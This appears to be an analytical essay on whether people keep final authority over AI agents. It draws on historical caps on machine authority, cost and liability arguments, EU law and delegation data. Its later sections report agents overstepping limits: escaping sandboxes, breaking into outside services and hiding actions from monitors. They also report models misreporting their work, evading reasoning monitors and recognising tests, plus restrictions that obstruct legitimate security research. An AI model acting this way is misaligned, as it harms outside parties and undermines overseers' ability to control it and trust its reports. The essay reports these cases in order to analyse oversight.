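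Planted errors also make these experiments hard to apply to ordinary work. Three of the six cases contained errors, a far higher rate than most real systems produce, and people tend to miss rare problems more often than frequent ones. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes the evidence for coming mostly from artificial checking tasks. Reviewers could catch a larger or smaller share of errors at work than in the laboratory.

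People who keep the final decision often use it. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, finds that judges frequently overrule risk scores. In a European Commission experiment, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues found that about 1,400 hiring and lending professionals followed the AI's advice in only 55% of cases, but the rate was the same whether or not the AI discriminated. These professionals pass the effect test, because their choices changed who got the job or the loan, but they did not provide the protection against biased machines that lawmakers expect.

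Control is weakest where the person can only let the machine proceed or stop it. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues call this "trivial monitoring" in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025), and illustrate the alternatives with a route planner. A driver offered one route can only accept or refuse it, a driver offered several can choose among them, and a driver who discusses the trip with the planner from the start can shape all of them. Missile launch crews and doctors clearing a queue of prescription renewals are like the first driver, while a judge hearing a case is closer to the third. Trivial monitoring can still prevent a disaster, but a tired or timid person is more likely to let errors pass.

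### How many cases pass all three tests

Here is how the eight lasting caps do on capability, authority and effect, with New York's ban on driverless taxis added because it is still in force:

| Case | Machine at least as good | Person decides | Person changes outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear launch | Unknown | Yes | Yes, when assessing alarms |
| Second pilot | Not yet | Yes | Yes |
| Sedation | Never compared | Yes | Probably |
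| Reading scans | Only for narrow tasks | Yes | Yes |
| Victoria line | Not in those tunnels | Yes, but no law requires it | Yes |
| US freight, second crew member | Unknown | Yes | Unproven |
| Courts | Disputed for bail, untestable for sentences | Yes | Yes |
| Baseball, unchallenged pitches | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Taxis, New York | Probably | Yes | Yes |

Only baseball clearly passes. New York probably does too, if Waymo's safety record elsewhere would carry over there, and the French Open's line judges may, since the men's tour already trusts the machine on clay. In both cases the period since machines caught up with people is short, while in baseball it is up to 18 years. However, baseball's challenge system has narrowed the umpires' authority since 2026.

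## Whether these conditions hold for AI systems

Major League Baseball can leave its umpires in charge because no rival league is using machines to call pitches and attract its fans. A company deciding whether an AI agent may act without approval usually faces more competitive pressure. But general-purpose agents do many kinds of work, and the nine conditions hold for some of it. The marks mean the same as in the earlier table.

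| Condition | Office and software work | Licensed work, such as medicine | Work inside AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gatekeeper | ○ | ● | ○ |
| Burden of proof | ○ | ◐ | ○ |
| Liable person | ◐ | ● | ◐ |
| Grave, visible errors | ○ | ● | ◐ |
| Little gained by speed | ○ | ◐ | ○ |
| Cheap person | ○ | ○ | ○ |
| Organised profession | ○ | ● | ○ |
| Public belief | ? | ◐ | ? |
| No rival gains | ○ | ◐ | ○ |

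Every lasting limit on machines' authority scored at least half a mark on each of four conditions: the burden of proof favored human control, errors were grave and visible, deciding faster brought little benefit, and no rival stood to gain by delegating the decision to a machine. Office and software work meets none of these conditions.

### Office and software work

The maker of a new autopilot has to satisfy regulators before it can be used on passenger flights, but AI companies mostly decide for themselves when to release a model. Nobody needs a licence to let an AI agent send invoices or rewrite a company's code. Regulators tend to get involved once people are using a model. Italy's data protection authority, for example, blocked ChatGPT in March 2023, four months after OpenAI released it, and let it return about four weeks later when the company had made changes.

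Releasing a system first puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict it. A product's default settings can shift the burden in the same way. In February 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, still asked users to approve each action by default. An automatic check is now the default, so users who want to approve every action have to change the settings.

Reviewers are also expensive compared with the work they check. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) lists GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's most capable public model, at $40 per million output tokens (short pieces of text). A task that produces 50,000 tokens therefore costs $2, plus the cost of whatever the model reads. A reviewer who earns $60 an hour and spends ten minutes checking the result would cost $10, five times as much as the output.

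Automatic monitoring is much cheaper than human review. OpenAI estimates that its internal monitoring adds about 20% to the computing it covers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). That would be 40 cents in this example, if prices followed computing costs. A firm that cares only about money will keep the human reviewer only if ten minutes of review saves it more than $10. The price of Astra has just fallen by 20%, and each cut makes the reviewer a larger share of the total cost.

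The delay a human reviewer adds can matter more than the reviewer's wage. Human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic as its model writes more of the code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The company called this a textbook example of Amdahl's law, the rule behind Gwern's argument about the slowest step.

Most mistakes in this kind of work are neither serious nor visible. In its study of AI agents, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of their actions were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, though that is still about 8,000 actions in a sample of nearly a million. A wrong figure in a spreadsheet can go unnoticed for months, and finding it does not lead to a public inquiry into whether a person should have checked it.

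Few office workers have an organisation that could insist on keeping a person in the role. Only about 6% of American private-sector employees belong to a union. Hollywood's screenwriters do, and after a strike of nearly five months in 2023 they won a contract under which studios cannot count a program as a writer. AI agents do more software engineering than any other kind of work, but most software engineers have no comparable protection. The public objects to machines in some roles. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, nearly three-quarters of Americans thought AI should play no part in advising people about their faith. Probably few people would object in the same way to AI preparing a sales report.

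Competitors can gain from delegating to AI agents almost at once, since agents need no new tunnels or platforms. On GitHub, the main website for sharing code, the share of projects that show signs of coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025, according to Anthropic's research on how people use Claude Code. AI companies also compete to sell delegation. OpenAI told customers in *GPT-6 Astra* that they could "delegate tasks with greater confidence" in its new model's judgement. A supplier that insists on restrictions can lose the customer, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon.

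The human role in final decisions is better protected in licensed fields such as medicine and law, because they already have gatekeepers. But Utah's prescribing pilot showed how quickly a state can waive a licence requirement.

### Who pays for an agent's mistake

Liability could make up for some of the missing conditions if companies had to pay for all the harm a reviewer would have prevented. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt about C$650 in damages.

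Responsibility was fairly clear in that case, since the airline ran the chatbot on its own website. It is much less clear when one company builds a model, another turns it into a product, a third sets it up, and the resulting agent deletes a customer's records. American courts have decided few such cases.

The EU has settled part of the question. Its revised product liability directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. Where technical complexity makes this too difficult to prove, a court can presume a defect if one seems likely. Makers cannot exclude or limit this liability by contract, so terms like Doctronic's $200 cap on damages would be no defence.

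However, only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, damage to personal property or the loss of personal data. A firm that loses a contract because an agent sent the wrong price cannot claim, so the directive offers the least protection for the office work that agents mostly do. In 2025 the European Commission also withdrew a separate proposal that would have made it easier to sue over negligence involving AI.

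The directive does not require anyone to keep a human reviewer either. In the earlier cost model, it increases the maker's share of the loss. This favours keeping a reviewer only as long as the reviewer prevents more harm than the review costs.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee "high-risk" systems effectively, a category that includes software for hiring, granting credit and marking exams. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, reject or reverse its output, and stop it. The system's design must also help that person stay aware of automation bias. These requirements are more specific than many of the policies Green criticised, but a person on the loop can usually meet them. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, where two people normally have to confirm a match before anyone acts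 on it.

These duties were supposed to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers have postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already cover. Even then, Article 14 will cover a general-purpose agent only when someone uses it for one of the listed purposes, which exclude most office work.

### How much people delegate now

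Some of the most detailed public measurements come from Anthropic's study of its own customers in late 2025 and early 2026. The median turn in Claude Code (the time the agent works before it stops) lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October and January, then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests it may have fallen because the number of users doubled, which made the sessions more varied, and because people returning from the holidays switched from hobby projects to more narrowly defined work.

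The longest turns grew smoothly over time, without the jumps at each release of a better Anthropic model that would be expected if autonomy depended only on capability. Anthropic concluded that users were giving its models less freedom than the models could handle. This gap comes from habit, since no rule stops users from closing it, and experienced users seem to be doing so. They let the agent run without approvals more often than new users do, but they also interrupt it more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They have moved from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed.

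Anthropic also looked at agents that other companies had built on its models. About 73% of their actions appeared to involve a human in some way, though not necessarily by approving each action. People were involved in 87% of actions in the simplest tasks but only 67% in the most complex ones. One reason is that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Mistakes are probably also harder to spot in complex tasks.

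All these figures describe one company's models. Claude itself classified the actions because privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the underlying data. Human involvement could be higher than it appears, because Anthropic cannot see whether a customer's staff review the work afterwards.

### Inside the AI companies

Delegation may be moving fastest where AI companies use their own models. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks Anthropic's staff gave it doubled, while their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude, under human supervision, had "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic produced these figures itself, used its own models for the ratings, and has a commercial interest in appearing to be ahead.

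OpenAI's figures suggest that agents depend more on people. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. The agents rarely did high-level planning.

AI research meets few of the conditions that kept the final decision with people in other fields. No licensing board decides whether a model may design an experiment, and the AI Act largely exempts research and testing before release. Researchers' time is expensive, each improvement can speed up the next, and every company knows that its rivals are trying to speed up their own research. Mistakes could be very serious, but outsiders may never hear of them. An outside victim might sue, but nobody has a claim if a badly supervised experiment harms no one outside the company.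 That leaves the companies to insist that a person make the final decision, and they gain the most from removing that person.

### Slow adoption or gradual erosion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are more optimistic about human control. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because organisations change more slowly than technology. Factory owners took about forty years to get the full benefit of electric motors, since they first had to redesign their buildings and how people worked in them.

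Narayanan and Kapoor expect change to be slowest in high-stakes work. Their example is a widely used program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases when outside researchers tested it in a hospital. Failures like this make buyers and regulators careful.

They respond to the argument from competition that a machine nobody can control is a bad product. Uber and Cruise abandoned their driverless cars after serious accidents, while the more cautious Waymo grew. Where the market does not deter recklessness enough, they expect regulators to act sector by sector, as regulators have with other dangerous technologies.

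Narayanan and Kapoor also think that control requires much less than approving every action. People can restrict what an agent has access to, audit its work and install circuit breakers that shut it down. The two predict that a growing share of human jobs will consist of this kind of supervision. On this view, it matters little that programmers have stopped clicking "approve", and it is weak evidence of what hospitals or power stations will do.

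Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues reach a much more pessimistic conclusion in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), without assuming that any AI system turns against people. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because employers need workers and states need taxpayers and soldiers. States that can fund themselves from oil instead of taxes tend to be less responsive to their citizens.

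If machines can do most of the work, any firm or ministry that keeps people involved in its decisions will be slower and more expensive than one that does not, so even leaders who want to keep people involved will come under pressure to stop. Handing over each decision may look sensible, because the machine might make that decision better. People could therefore lose control without anyone having chosen to give it up.

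Kulveit and colleagues don't think people can rely on regulation to prevent this, because governments face the same pressures. A state that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to restrain them, and may need AI to write the rules and check compliance. Human control could become nominal across a whole society, with people still voting, sitting on boards and signing documents but understanding less and less of what they sign.

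Much of the disagreement is about who is harmed by bad delegation. An airline that crashes a plane suffers along with its passengers, and in fields like that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right. But if the harm falls on other people, or is spread too thinly to trace, competition rewards the firm that removes the person from the decision. The history of caps doesn't settle the disagreement, because caps lasted where rivals had little to gain, and Kulveit and colleagues describe a world in which rivals gain almost everywhere.

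The measurements so far give some support to both sides. Software accounted for nearly half of the agent actions in Anthropic's sample, and no other field for more than a few per cent, as one would expect if risky fields adopt AI slowly. But users of Claude Code already spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. Some of the supervision that Narayanan and Kapoor are counting on is also automatic. In the monitoring system that Help Net Security describes, one set of programs watches OpenAI's models as they produce each piece of text, and another investigates anything suspicious. If the programs find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

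### Agents that exceed their permissions

Feng, McDonald and Zhang treat an agent's autonomy as a design decision and define five levels of it, each named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. At the approver level, the agent works alone but asks the user for approval before certain consequential steps.

They also propose "autonomy certificates", issued by an outside body, that would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. That body could be the missing gatekeeper, but only if customers or the law required a certificate.

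A design decision works only if the machine stays within its design, and earlier machines generally did. When an autopilot can't handle a situation, it disconnects and sounds a warning. Automatic flight-control software contributed to two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. The software was using false data from a sensor, but it did what Boeing had built it to do and did not try to control anything else.

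Some AI agents search for ways around their limits. OpenAI reports that its earlier models stopped and went back to the user when they reached the edge of their *sandbox*, a closed environment meant to contain them. A newer model often kept trying, including by looking for ways to act outside the sandbox. In one mild case, it was told to post its results only to Slack, a messaging service, but it submitted them on GitHub because the rules of the benchmark it was working on called for that.

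Other cases were serious. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also broke into four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's agents also probed American government websites in an episode that involved Medicare. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Anthropic has disclosed incidents of its own.

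Requiring a person's approval protects people only if the machine waits for the answer. Engineers can assume that an autopilot will wait, but an AI agent that looks for ways around obstacles may act without approval unless barriers prevent it. This is the main difference between AI agents and the machines in the earlier cases. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI risks, found a weakness in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring.

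An approver also depends on the agent's own account of what it has done. According to OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra, the model is more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles it encountered. In some tests it was also better at evading programs that monitor its written reasoning, which troubled the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Someone who approves work based on such an account is in a position like that of a president who receives a warning of an attack after software has processed it.

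There is some evidence that agents can get better at respecting limits. OpenAI built a test, informed by the Hugging Face incident, of whether a model will exceed its authority when given a very hard or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards of its public version, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, while OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra never did. But a good result counts for less if the model can tell it is being tested, and GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did. Within weeks of publishing the result, OpenAI held back Astra's next version, partly over the same problem.

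### What OpenAI paused, shelved and restricted

Competition did not stop OpenAI from imposing several limits on itself in 2026.

| Limit | When it began | Status at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pause in one kind of training for models due for release | Announced 18 August | Ended after two weeks |
| Hold on the largest planned training run | Announced 18 August | Ended 28 August |
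| Pause in training the most capable models | September | Ended 1 October, after 11 days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra held back | Late September | Replaced by GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |
| Restrictions on help with hacking | September | In force, and stricter in GPT-6.2 |

OpenAI said its new security standards had caused significant costs and delays to its research. It accepted them while competing with Anthropic for business customers and raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). This shows that competition does not always override caution immediately.

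But the pauses were short and narrow. OpenAI stressed in *Pacing our model development* that the August measures did not pause all research, training or products. It also decided for itself when to stop and what level of safety was enough to restart. OpenAI has promised to slow down or stop whenever it finds that continuing "would pose an unacceptable safety risk". That promise lets work continue until someone finds a danger, whereas European regulators expect anyone who wants to remove a pilot to show beforehand that doing so is safe.

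OpenAI came closer to the aviation approach in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The company stopped training its most capable models and had teams of agents try to break out of its systems. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, cut off the models' internet access and resumed training. It also told METR and Redwood that it had patched the weaknesses they had earlier found in its production safeguards, but neither group had verified this.

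Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra went further, because it meant giving up a product that was nearly ready. OpenAI said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of work it had done. Its replacement came out less than two months later. The reporting problem does not seem to be fully solved, since GPT-6.2 Astra omits obstacles from its reports more often than GPT-6 Astra did.

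OpenAI kept all these limits only until it judged its models or its defences good enough, as the coupling claim would predict. Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons also depends on the models being unreliable. The limits show that a company can stop, but not that it would keep a person in charge of a machine it trusted.

The restrictions on hacking are harder to reconcile with the claim. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, it allowed the model to help only with defensive work, such as checking code for flaws, and planned to allow more for vetted users, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. GPT-6.2 Astra is better at hacking. In a test on recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and its software engine, it ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra.

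OpenAI responded by tightening the default restrictions, so the new model is more capable than the old one but is allowed to do less. According to Infobae, OpenAI acknowledges that this obstructs some legitimate security research, and that the new model is less useful than the old one even for permitted cybersecurity work.

The stricter safeguards probably cost OpenAI less than a limit on ordinary office work would have. OpenAI introduced them together with lower prices for Astra (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates*, 2026), so most customers got a better model for less money. The safeguards limit which tasks the model will do and for whom, but they don't require anyone to approve its actions. A vetted customer might therefore be able to let it work alone on tasks that others can't request.

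OpenAI could lift the restrictions with its next release, since no law appears to require them. A rival with looser rules would give it a reason to do so. Anthropic has called for a global mechanism, verifiable by outsiders, for slowing or pausing AI development. If it worked, companies could hold back without falling behind competitors, but governments have not agreed on one.
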